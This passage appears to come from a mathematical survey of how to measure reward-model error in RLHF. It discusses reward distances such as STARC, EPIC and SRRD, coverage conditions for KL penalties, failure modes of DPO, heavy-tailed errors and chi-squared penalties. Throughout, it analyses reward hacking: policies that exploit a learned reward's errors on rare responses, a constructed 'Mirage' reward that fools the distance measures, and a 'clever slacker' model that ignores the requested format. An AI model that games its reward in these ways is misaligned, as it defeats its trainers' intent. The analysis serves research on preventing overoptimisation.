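where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from $s$ under $\pi$ and $S'$ comes from the environment. The result is the amount gained by taking action $a$ once and then following $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ from the start. The next step divides $c(r)$ by its size according to some norm, such as $L_2$, the square root of the sum of squares. The last step takes the distance between the two standardised rewards.

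In the three-response example, the prompt can be treated as the only state, which returns after every response. If $\pi$ chooses uniformly, canonicalising subtracts the average of the three rewards from each one.

| Response | True reward | Centred | Normalised | Learned reward | Centred | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.37 | −0.81 |
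| Bad | 0 | −0.50 | −0.71 | 1.1 | 0.23 | 0.51 |

The normalised values differ by 0.41, 0.81 and 1.22, which gives an $L_2$ distance of 1.52. On this scale, opposite rewards are 2 apart and uncorrelated rewards are 1.41 apart, so the faulty model is slightly farther from the true reward than an uncorrelated reward would be. Its mean squared error on the data was only 0.000121. The model that adds 10 to the true reward and the model that multiplies it by 10 both have a distance of 0.

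### Soundness and completeness

Write $J_1$ and $J_2$ for expected returns under two reward functions $r_1$ and $r_2$. Skalse and colleagues call a distance $d$ sound if there is a constant $U$ such that, for all reward functions and all pairs of policies with $J_2(\pi_2) \ge J_2(\pi_1)$,

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \;\le\; U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)\, d(r_1,r_2).$$

Let $r_1$ be the true reward and $r_2$ the learned one. If $\pi_2$ has at least as high a return as $\pi_1$ under $r_2$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ lowers the true return by at most a fraction $U d$ of the gap between the best and worst policies. Ordinary regret is the case where $\pi_1$ is the best policy for the true reward and $\pi_2$ is the best policy for the learned one.

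The bound also covers optimisers that stop early. A KL-penalised policy never scores below the reference policy on the learned reward, so its true reward can fall below the reference policy's by at most the same amount.

A distance is complete if there is a positive constant $\ell$ such that, for any two reward functions, some switch approved by $r_2$ loses at least $\ell\, d(r_1,r_2)$ of the range under $r_1$. The distance must also be 0 when all policies are equally good under both rewards. If a distance is both sound and complete, it is small exactly when the largest possible loss is small.

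Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC distance is sound and complete when the sets of states and actions are finite. Soundness follows from a bound on returns. If the learned and true rewards, once standardised, differ by at most $\delta$ on every transition, any policy's returns under them differ by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Comparing two policies involves two such errors, so a switch that doesn't lower the return under the learned reward can lower it under the true reward by at most twice that. Undoing the normalisation converts this loss to the true reward's original scale.

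For a single repeated prompt, normalising each reward by its range (highest minus lowest) and measuring the largest difference between the two rewards gives $U = 2$. Suppose a reward model scores the good, fair and bad responses 1, 0.6 and 0, while their true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. After standardising, the learned reward differs from the true reward by at most 0.067, so an approved switch loses at most 13% of the range. The worst actual loss is 10%, which comes from switching from a mix of 60% good and 40% bad responses to always giving the fair response. The learned reward is 0.6 for both policies, but the true reward falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The greedy policy has no regret because it always gives the good response.

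Any two distances that are both sound and complete also differ by at most a constant factor. Skalse and colleagues explain this geometrically. A policy's return is the dot product of the reward function with a list of how often, with discounting, the policy makes each transition. The lists for all policies form a many-sided solid, and each reward function defines a direction of improvement on it. The STARC distance between two reward functions is within a constant factor of the angle between their directions.

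Gleave and colleagues observe that no reward distance can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. If actions have no effect on what happens, all policies may earn the same reward, however different the reward functions are. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a distance computed for one environment may not be valid in another. Anyone who wants a guarantee after deployment has to compute the distance with the deployment environment's transitions.

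### Why EPIC's regret bound does not make it sound

EPIC has a regret bound of its own. If the coverage distribution gives every transition at least $1/K$ of the probability it has at any step under either reward's best policy, then the regret under $r_1$ of using the policy that is best for $r_2$ is at most

$$\frac{16K\,\|r_1\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; d_{\text{EPIC}}(r_1,r_2).$$

The number $K$ is a concentrability coefficient, so this bound already contains a coverage condition. The problem is $\|r_1\|_2$, the overall size of the reward function. It can be enormous even when the best and worst policies earn almost the same reward, so a loss that is small compared with $\|r_1\|_2$ can still be as large as the whole gap between those policies.

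The EPIC distance between two rewards can be small even when they rank all policies in opposite order. For example, in a task with two states and two actions, the first action always leads to the first state and the second action to the second state. Reward $r_1$ gives 1 for the first action, $r_2$ gives −1 for it, and both give 0 for the second. Both also assign 100 to the impossible event in which the first action leads to the second state. This large shared value dominates the correlation, so the EPIC distance with uniform distributions is only 0.009. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the best and worst policies differ by 10 in return, but the upper bound on regret is at least 600.

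A coverage distribution limited to possible transitions would give this pair a distance of 1, revealing the difference, but the general problem would remain. In a random environment, a bonus of 100 when a coin lands heads and a penalty of 100 when it lands tails also cancel in expectation, and both outcomes are possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment, and the same holds for any similar distance that removes shaping but not redistribution.

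EPIC can also assign a large distance to equivalent rewards. In another example with two states and two actions, only the first action in the first state earns anything. Under $r_1$ it earns 1 if the agent stays in that state and 0.1 if it moves to the other, and under $r_2$ these amounts are swapped. Under both rewards, taking this action in the first state is the only choice with a positive expected reward, so they rank policies identically whatever the transition probabilities. With uniform distributions and $\gamma = 0.9$, their EPIC distance is 0.70, almost the value for uncorrelated rewards.

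DARD has a milder form of the problem. The last term of its canonical form pairs states that follow $s$ with states that follow $s'$, and the agent may be unable to move directly between them. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, the agent visits three states in a fixed loop, and two reward functions that are zero on every possible transition can have a positive DARD distance because they differ on impossible ones. Wulfe and colleagues give no regret bound for DARD, and nobody has shown whether one exists.

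### How well the distances predict regret

To see how much these flaws matter in practice, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, where each action could lead to only about five states. Most random rewards are nearly unrelated, so the researchers also generated pairs at different distances by moving from one reward towards another in 16 steps. For each pair, they calculated the loss under one reward from using the best policy for the other, as a share of the possible range. They then swapped the two rewards and averaged the two losses.

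With $L_2$ norms throughout, the correlation with this regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC. The table also gives results for other norms, but omits versions without normalisation.

| Canonicalisation | Correlation with $L_2$ norms | Highest with any norms | Lowest with any norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
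| Value-based, shaping only | 0.782 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| STARC | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

The distance with the highest correlation, 0.876, does not remove redistribution and so is not a STARC distance. With well-chosen norms, DARD also has a higher correlation than the $L_2$ version of STARC. STARC's clearer advantage is that no choice of norms makes its correlation very low, although skipping normalisation lowers its $L_2$ correlation to 0.146.

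The experiment uses random rewards rather than reward models trained on human choices, and it compares only best policies, whereas the theorems cover every pair of policies. It supports the claim that removing more of the harmless differences gives a better measure, but it does not establish how small a distance must be before a learned reward is safe to optimise.

The problem of absolute size is worse in larger tasks. Skalse and colleagues estimated STARC distances by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with 11 continuous state variables. The true reward and a shaped version of it are equivalent, so their distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimates were in the right order, at 1.26 for a reward with an extra, less important target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the true reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute the inflated numbers to noise, which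 always adds to a sum of absolute values. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the estimate for the negative was below the exact distance of 2. Independent noise in the two standardised rewards would account for both errors, because it moves every distance towards 1.41. Whatever the cause, these estimates were too inaccurate to give a useful number in the soundness bound.

Gleave and colleagues tested learned reward models, including one trained on synthetic preferences, in a maze where a point has to move around a wall. Measured on transitions from random movement, the preference model's EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.07, and two models learned from demonstrations had distances of 0.57 and 0.78. Policies trained on these three models had returns of −5.6, −27.3 and −30.7 respectively, compared with −5.2 for a policy trained on the true reward. The preference model also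 did well in a second maze with the wall moved.

They then designed a reward, called Mirage, to make the method fail. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the real goal. Random movement seldom reaches that spot, and an expert heading for the goal almost never does. The EPIC distance was 0.017 with random coverage and 0.00005 with expert coverage, so in both cases Mirage was judged closer to the true reward than the preference model was. The policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4. A mixture of random and expert behaviour reached the spot often enough to raise the distance to 0.40.

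### Distances when few transitions are sampled

In Mirage, the sample misses a real disagreement. Missing transitions can also create a false one. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, point out that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Even when most transitions are absent, the usual estimate of EPIC's canonical form divides by the full number, so the potentials fail to cancel.

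They demonstrated the effect with eight states and 1,000 random shapings of a constant reward. These shaped rewards are all equivalent, so they should have the same canonical value. The standard deviation of the canonical values was 0 when every transition was sampled, 2.84 when about a third were missing, and 7.36 when about 77% were missing.

Their remedy is the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD). Write $m(X,Y)$ for the average reward of moves from the states in $X$ to the states in $Y$. Let $F$ be the states that follow $s$ and $G$ the states that follow $F$, and let $F'$ and $G'$ be the same for $s'$. Let $B_0$ be the starting states of all sampled transitions and $B_1$ the states that follow them. The canonical form is then

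$$\begin{aligned} r(s,a,s') - m(s,F) &+ \gamma\big[m(s',F') - m(B_0,B_1) + m(B_0,G) - m(F,G)\big]\\ &+ \gamma^2\big[m(F',G') - m(B_1,G')\big]. \end{aligned}$$

The averages $m(s,F)$, $m(s',F')$ and $m(B_0,B_1)$ correspond to EPIC's three terms. The other four averages cancel the potentials that remain after these three. Most of the averages involve moves that the environment actually produces, so the sample is likely to contain those moves.

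Nyanhongo and colleagues derive upper bounds on the shaping that remains, relative to the size of the reward. The bounds are $M/Z$ for EPIC, $2M/3Z$ for DARD and $M/3Z$ for SRRD, where $M$ is the largest potential and $Z$ is the largest reward. The proof assumes that almost no transitions of the kind the environment produces are missing. The measure also divides by the number of terms in the formula, which is eight for SRRD and four for EPIC, so some of SRRD's advantage may come from that division.

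The experiments are better evidence. On 20-by-20 grids with movement restricted to adjacent squares, Nyanhongo and colleagues compared samples from two equivalent rewards. SRRD came much closer to the correct distance of 0 than the alternatives, while EPIC did barely better than comparing the raw rewards. They also used each distance to identify which agent a reward function came from, in seven domains including StarCraft II and hospital records. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24.

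SRRD removes potential shaping but not redistribution, so it does not have STARC's guarantees. Nyanhongo and colleagues left STARC out of the comparison because it requires value functions, which can take about as much computation as training a policy, and avoiding that computation is the main reason to compare rewards directly. STARC may need less computation than that, since it works with any fixed policy, even a random one, and Skalse and colleagues describe how to estimate the policy's values by sampling. The objection largely does not apply to language models with one-step episodes, because the value of a prompt is the average score of some sampled responses.

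### What preference data can and cannot bound

In RLHF, the more serious obstacle is that all of these distances compare the learned reward with the true one, which nobody has. Gleave and colleagues suggest a stand-in. If a benchmark's designers spend heavily on a proxy reward whose distance from the true reward is at most $\epsilon$, the triangle inequality gives

$$d(\hat r, r^*) \le d(\hat r, r_{\text{proxy}}) + \epsilon.$$

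This works if someone can establish $\epsilon$, but a proxy trained on more human comparisons has the original problem. Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing several learned rewards, since a large cluster of similar ones is more likely to be correct. However, models trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistakes about responses missing from those comparisons.

Low error on the preference data does not solve this either. The strength of the theorems' guarantees depends on coverage through their constants. In the three-response example, suppose one canonicalises with the data distribution as $\pi$ and weights the norms by the data, as one would when estimating the distance from sampled responses. Every response still has positive weight, so the result is a STARC distance. The faulty model's distance from the true reward is then 0.04 instead of 1.52, although its greedy policy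 still loses the whole range of true reward. The soundness theorem still holds because the constant $U$ for this distance is at least 23. $U$ would be larger if the responses were rarer, and a language model has far more possible responses than anyone can sample.

If safety were defined using an unweighted STARC distance as the error measure, every data distribution would be safe at a matching regret limit. Bounding the error at every response has the same effect. The objection to both is that comparisons drawn from a distribution with thin coverage do not show whether either condition holds. STARC distances identify which reward errors can mislead a policy, but finding those errors still requires data where they occur.

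Judging closeness by the worst pair of policies is also stricter than necessary for many optimisers. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised policy trained on the faulty model has a regret of 0.004, even though the distance is 1.52. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of regret is strong and that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances.

The distances are too lenient for RLHF in one respect, because they ignore the scale of a reward, which affects the outcome of KL-penalised optimisation. Anyone using such a distance to approve a reward model for this kind of training would have to check the scale separately.

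### Whether jumps in the policy contradict a bound on regret

*The Policy Cliff* proves that an arbitrarily small change in a reward function can cause a large jump in the best policy. This appears to challenge the whole approach, since a small distance between rewards may not guarantee anything.

The jumps happen when actions tie for best. Suppose two actions tie in some state and a rule picks the first. A new reward arbitrarily close to the old one can make the second action strictly better, so the best policy must switch to it completely. Randomising evenly among the tied actions does not prevent the jump. If $m$ actions tie, making one of them strictly best still moves $(m-1)/m$ of the policy's probability, at least half, onto that action.

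The same paper proves that the values of actions do not jump. Let $Q^*_r(s,a)$ be the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Then

$$\max_{s,a}\big|Q^*_{r_1}(s,a) - Q^*_{r_2}(s,a)\big| \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a}\big|r_1(s,a) - r_2(s,a)\big|.$$

This removes the apparent conflict. A tiny change in the reward can reverse the choice only between actions whose values were almost equal, so the reversal barely lowers the true reward. If two responses both have a true reward of 1 and their learned rewards are 1 and 1.001, the greedy policy always gives the second one and has no regret. A regret bound limits the loss in true reward, but policies that satisfy it can still behave differently.

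A jump does damage when actions tie under the learned reward but not under the true one. *The Policy Cliff* describes one version of this, the "clever slacker", in which a model gives correct answers but ignores the requested format because training rewarded only correctness. Suppose a correct answer in the right format is truly worth 1, a correct answer in the wrong format 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, while the learned reward is 1, 1 and 0. A negligible change to the learned reward can then make the policy always use the wrong format, at a regret of 0.5. But the two rewards were not close to begin with, because they differ by as much as 0.33 when normalised by range, which allows a regret of up to 0.67.

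*The Policy Cliff* argues that behaviour matters in its own right for language models, because users read the text and not its score. An abrupt change of tone between two versions of a chatbot may annoy people even if the reward model scores both versions almost the same. But if people care about such a change, the true reward should include it, and a learned reward that leaves it out is again further from the true reward than it seemed.

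The paper shows that adding a bonus for randomness to the objective makes the policy change smoothly with the reward. This is useful when predictable behaviour matters as well as low regret, but it makes the policy somewhat less optimal. The KL penalty has a similar effect in the one-step setting. If no response's score changes by more than $\delta$, each response's probability under the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a change of at most about 2%.

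## The view that the policy should stay near the data

If an optimised policy gives only responses that the reference policy already gives fairly often, the reward model's errors on other responses do no harm. On this view, the data need to cover only responses near those the reference policy gives, and the optimiser has to stay within that range. Data collectors can simply sample responses from the reference policy. They don't need to define a distance between reward functions or search over pessimistic reward models. Most RLHF systems already include a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference policy, so the main question is whether that penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate.

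### Coverage inside a KL ball

Song and colleagues state the idea as a condition on the reference policy, which in their analysis also supplies the labelled responses. Take every policy whose average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$. These policies form a "KL ball". Local coverage requires that

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}} \quad\text{for every } \pi \text{ in the ball.}$$

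The local constant is never larger than the one for global coverage.

The condition is useful only if the optimiser returns a policy inside the ball. It does so when the reward model's scores stay between $-R'$ and $R'$. The reference policy pays no KL penalty, and the optimised policy does at least as well on the penalised objective, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r], \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \le\ \frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

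Setting $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}} = 2R'/\beta$ in the change of measure gives the earlier guarantee for RLHF, that the shortfall is at most a constant times $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The limit on scores is realistic because practitioners routinely clip or normalise rewards. Without it, a reward model could score a rare response so highly that the policy would produce it almost every time, however strong the penalty.

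### How DPO can leave the data

Estimating the KL divergence requires samples from the new policy. PPO draws them during training, but DPO looks only at the fixed dataset. Song and colleagues prove that the difference matters with an example of three responses. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ and never gives $y_3$. The best policy under the KL-penalised true reward, $\pi^*$, therefore never gives $y_3$ either. Now consider a policy that shrinks both of the other probabilities by the same factor:

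$$\pi(y_1)=\pi^*(y_1)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta},\qquad \pi(y_2)=\pi^*(y_2)\,e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}.$$

The policy's implicit reward is too low by exactly $\sqrt\varepsilon$ on each, so its mean squared error on the data is $\varepsilon$. But the two probabilities now sum to less than 1, and the remainder goes to $y_3$. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy produces $y_3$ 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and its penalised reward is minus infinity.

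The infinity comes from the penalty, not from the true reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving 9.5% of the probability to $y_3$ lowers the expected true reward by at most 0.095. The drop can be much larger without the proof's assumption that the implicit reward is accurate in absolute terms, which comparisons cannot guarantee because they reveal only differences. DPO's loss on this dataset depends only on the ratio between the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$ (relative to the reference policy's). A policy that gives $y_3$ 99% of the time and splits the remaining 1% between $y_1$ and $y_2$ in the right proportion therefore fits the comparisons perfectly. Song and colleagues use the same lack of constraint to prove that identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss, can fail even with unlimited data.

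Under global coverage, DPO's shortfall is at most a constant times $C_{\text{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Global coverage is therefore both necessary and sufficient for DPO in the worst case, whereas local coverage is enough for RLHF with sampling.

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO) as a remedy. It maximises DPO's fit to the comparisons minus $\lambda$ times the KL divergence. HyPO estimates the divergence from responses that the current policy generates during training. These responses need no labels, and the method needs no separate reward model. Ideally one would impose the limit $2R'/\beta$ directly, but $R'$ is unknown in this setting, so $\lambda$ has to be tuned.

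They tested HyPO on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human judgments of summaries, using Pythia language models of two sizes. The win rates are based on GPT-4's judgments, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model size | Method | Win rate | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters | DPO | 42.17% | 44.90 |
| 1.4 billion parameters | HyPO | 46.44% | 27.07 |
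| 2.8 billion parameters | DPO | 44.39% | 68.95 |
| 2.8 billion parameters | HyPO | 50.50% | 48.98 |

HyPO changes only the KL term, so these results are fairly direct evidence that sampling from the policy helps. The chat results are harder to interpret because HyPO's training there also included a penalty on length, so the KL term may not account for all of HyPO's advantage over DPO. Starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, HyPO raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 26.0% to 30.7%, while DPO raised it to 28.4%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO lowered the starting model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO left it about the same, at 8.09.

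HyPO still did worse than PPO at summarisation. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory doesn't explain every advantage of RLHF, and suggest that a separately learned reward may generalise better.

### How much room a small KL divergence leaves

Local coverage always holds with some finite constant, but the constant can be very large. Song and colleagues point out that if a policy gives a response with probability $p$, a KL divergence of $\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}$ allows a density ratio of roughly $e^{\varepsilon_{\text{kl}}/p}$. For example, a policy with a KL divergence of only 0.1 that gives some response 1% of the time can be giving it about 22,000 times as often as the reference policy does.

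The trained summarisers are further away than that. HyPO's average log ratio for the larger model is 48.98, so a typical summary is about $e^{49}$, or $2\times10^{21}$, times as likely under the new policy as under the reference policy. The largest ratio is at least as big. With a constant $C$ that large, no realistic in-distribution error would make $C\sqrt\varepsilon$ small, so the theorem cannot explain why those policies are good.

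In the three-response example, where the reward model overrates a rare bad response, whether the KL penalty works depends on its strength, $\beta$. With the data distribution as the reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the penalised policy gives the bad response about 0.05% of the time. At $\beta=0.01$ it does so about 81.5% of the time, and the average true reward falls to 0.185, compared with 0.75 for the reference policy. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then only about 7.2 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), well below the divergences of the trained summarisers.

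The local coverage theorem does not distinguish these two cases. With scores up to 1.1 and $\beta = 0.1$, it places the policy in a ball of radius 22 nats. A policy that always gives the bad response is only 9.2 nats from the center, so the ball contains every policy and the local constant equals the global one, 10,000.

The difference comes from the exact solution of the penalised objective. The bad response scores 0.1 higher than the good one, so optimisation multiplies its probability relative to the good response by $e^{0.1/\beta}$. That factor is 2.7 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.01$. The bad response starts out 5,000 times rarer, so it becomes more likely than the good one when $0.1/\beta$ exceeds $\log 5{,}000 \approx 8.5$, or $\beta$ is below about 0.012.

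The protection that rarity gives against an overestimate therefore grows only logarithmically. If a response becomes ten times rarer, it needs $\beta \log 10$ more score to offset this, or about 0.023 at $\beta = 0.01$. A KL penalty works when errors grow more slowly than this as responses become rarer, but low average error on the data does not ensure that they do.

### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the extreme version of this failure in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target.) They write the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the reference policy produces very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows. Incomes and stock returns are common examples. The normal distribution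 is light-tailed.

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses are heavy-tailed. Then for any target score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the average score, and the KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{score}>t)}.$$

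If the probability of scoring above $t$ falls like $e^{-t}$, its negative logarithm is $t$, and the KL divergence stays near $c$, the gain in average score. With a heavy tail, the negative logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the KL divergence goes to zero as $t$ grows. For example, if the probability is $1/t^3$, making one response in 100 score above 1,000 adds 10 to the average score with a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Making one in 10,000 score above 100,000 adds the same amount with about 0.002 nats.

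If the true reward is light-tailed, a KL divergence this small can barely change its average, so nearly all of the extra score is error and the policy is no better than the reference policy.

The result shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They consider failure more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score only by exploiting worse errors or by giving up quality.

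They also prove that if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for strings that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03, whereas the theorem describes gains that need little divergence. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

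Light tails are not enough, because the independence assumption is doubtful. In the three-response example, scores never exceed 1.1, so a heavy tail is impossible, but the policy still fails at $\beta=0.01$ because the reward model overrates the worst response. Kwa and colleagues give a case where errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only on middling responses. Selecting for very high scores then yields middling responses. They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why optimisation lowers true reward in experiments even when the reward models look light-tailed.

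Clipping the reward to a fixed range prevents the extreme failure but can introduce another error. For example, a trading system has no incentive to avoid very large losses if its reward ignores their size.

### Penalties based on the chi-squared divergence

A natural response is to charge more for rare responses. The chi-squared divergence does this by averaging the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

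$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]-1.$$

In the three-response example, a policy that gives the bad response 15% of the time and otherwise follows the data has a KL divergence of 0.96 but a chi-squared divergence of about 225.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that this is the right quantity to penalise. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of reward differences on pairs from the reference policy. By the change of measure, the learned reward overestimates a policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most about $\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}$. Subtracting a penalty of $\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2$ leaves

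$$\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\,\varepsilon}-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\chi^2\ \le\ \sqrt{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2\beta},$$

which does not depend on the policy. Far from the data the penalty always outgrows the possible error, so the optimiser gains nothing by going there. This makes the penalty a form of pessimism that needs no search over reward models. The step fails for the KL divergence, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have a huge chi-squared divergence.

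Their algorithm, chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO), changes one line of DPO. It replaces DPO's $\log z$ with $z + \log z$, where $z$ is the density ratio between the policy and the reference policy. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the reward could then not be recovered from the policy. The algorithm also clips the reward differences computed from $z + \log z$.

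The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry choices, comparisons drawn from the reference policy, implicit rewards within a fixed range, and a family of policies $\Pi$ that contains the best one under the combined penalty. Write $C = 1+\chi^2(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ for the coverage of any policy $\pi^*$ that one would like to match. Leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards, the shortfall against $\pi^*$ is at most of the order of

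$$\sqrt{\frac{C\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}\;+\;\beta\,C\;+\;\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta\,n}.$$

The middle term is the reward lost because of the penalty, and the last term is the damage from overoptimisation. With the best $\beta$, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{C/n}$, but that $\beta$ depends on $C$, which is unknown. Setting $\beta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ avoids the need to know $C$ but replaces $\sqrt C$ with $C$ in the bound. The omitted factors grow exponentially with the range of rewards, as $\kappa$ does in the earlier bounds.

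The improvement is easiest to see in the shape of the optimised policy. Under a KL penalty, density ratios can grow to the order of $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the range of rewards. Huang and colleagues show that with the chi-squared term they cannot exceed the order of $1+R/\beta$. For a pure chi-squared penalty with weight $\beta/2$, the solution is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\frac{\max\{0,\ \hat r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\}}{\beta},$$

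where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The score raises the probability linearly instead of exponentially. The table applies both penalties to the three-response example.

| $\beta$ | Share of bad responses, KL penalty | Share of bad responses, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 81.5% | 0.12% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10% |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 100% |

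The two penalties measure different things, so equal values of $\beta$ are not equally strict. A fairer comparison is the range of $\beta$ that keeps regret low. Regret stays below 0.01 for $\beta$ between about 0.026 and 0.127 with the KL penalty, and between about 0.001 and 0.26 with the chi-squared penalty. The chi-squared penalty therefore leaves much more room for error in tuning here, though it still fails when $\beta$ is small enough.

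Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which tuning is harder. It has four actions and $n$ comparisons. The reference policy picks a safe action, worth 0.5, half the time. It picks each of two rare actions with probability $1/(2n)$. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0. The last action is also worth 0. With a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows, neither rare action appears in the data, so a learner may mistake the worthless rare action for the good one. No method can reliably find the best action, but a sensible method should at least match the safe action's value.

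With $n=1{,}000$ and $\beta=1/\sqrt n\approx0.032$, a misled DPO policy picks the worthless action more than 99.9% of the time, while a misled χPO policy picks it less than 1% of the time. DPO can still do well on this problem with a larger weight, losing only about 0.03 compared with the safe action at $\beta\approx0.145$. Huang and colleagues describe a more elaborate problem in which DPO fails for every value of $\beta$. Adding a supervised loss that rewards imitation of the reference policy, a popular fix, does not prevent the failure.

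In the four-action problem at small $\beta$, DPO also lowers the probability of every action in the data. Unlike in Song and colleagues' case with shared features, the lost probability goes to an action that there is no good reason to prefer.

A chi-squared penalty reduces the coverage requirement to one good policy, but a poorly covered policy remains out of reach even if the reward model is right about it. Suppose the rare response in the three-response example really were worth 1.1. With $\beta=0.01$, the chi-squared penalty would still hold its probability to 0.12% and lose about 0.10 of true reward, while the KL penalty would lose about 0.02. The optimiser receives the same scores whether the rare response is bad or excellent, so it cannot exclude a bad one without also excluding an excellent one. Huang and colleagues' coverage measure also does not account for shared features, whereas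 Zhu and colleagues' coefficient does.

### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the same divergence from different assumptions. Their proxy reward can be learned from comparisons or written by hand. It only needs a positive correlation, here called $q$, with the true reward on the states and actions that a base policy visits. They say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

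Write $\hat J$ for the average learned reward, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the true and learned rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1q\left(\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-q^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

for every policy that does only things the base policy sometimes does. To prove it, shift and scale both rewards so that they have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and subtract $q$ times the true one from the learned one. What remains has variance $1-q^2$, and by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality its average can change by at most $\sqrt{(1-q^2)\chi^2}$ when the policy changes.

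The bound is close to the true values in the three-response example, where the correlation is 0.999. For the policy that always gives the good response, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.239 in true reward, and the actual gain is 0.250. For the policy that always gives the bad response, it allows a loss of 0.750, which is almost exactly the actual loss. A correlation of 0.999 on the data is therefore compatible with the worst possible policy if the chi-squared divergence is large enough.

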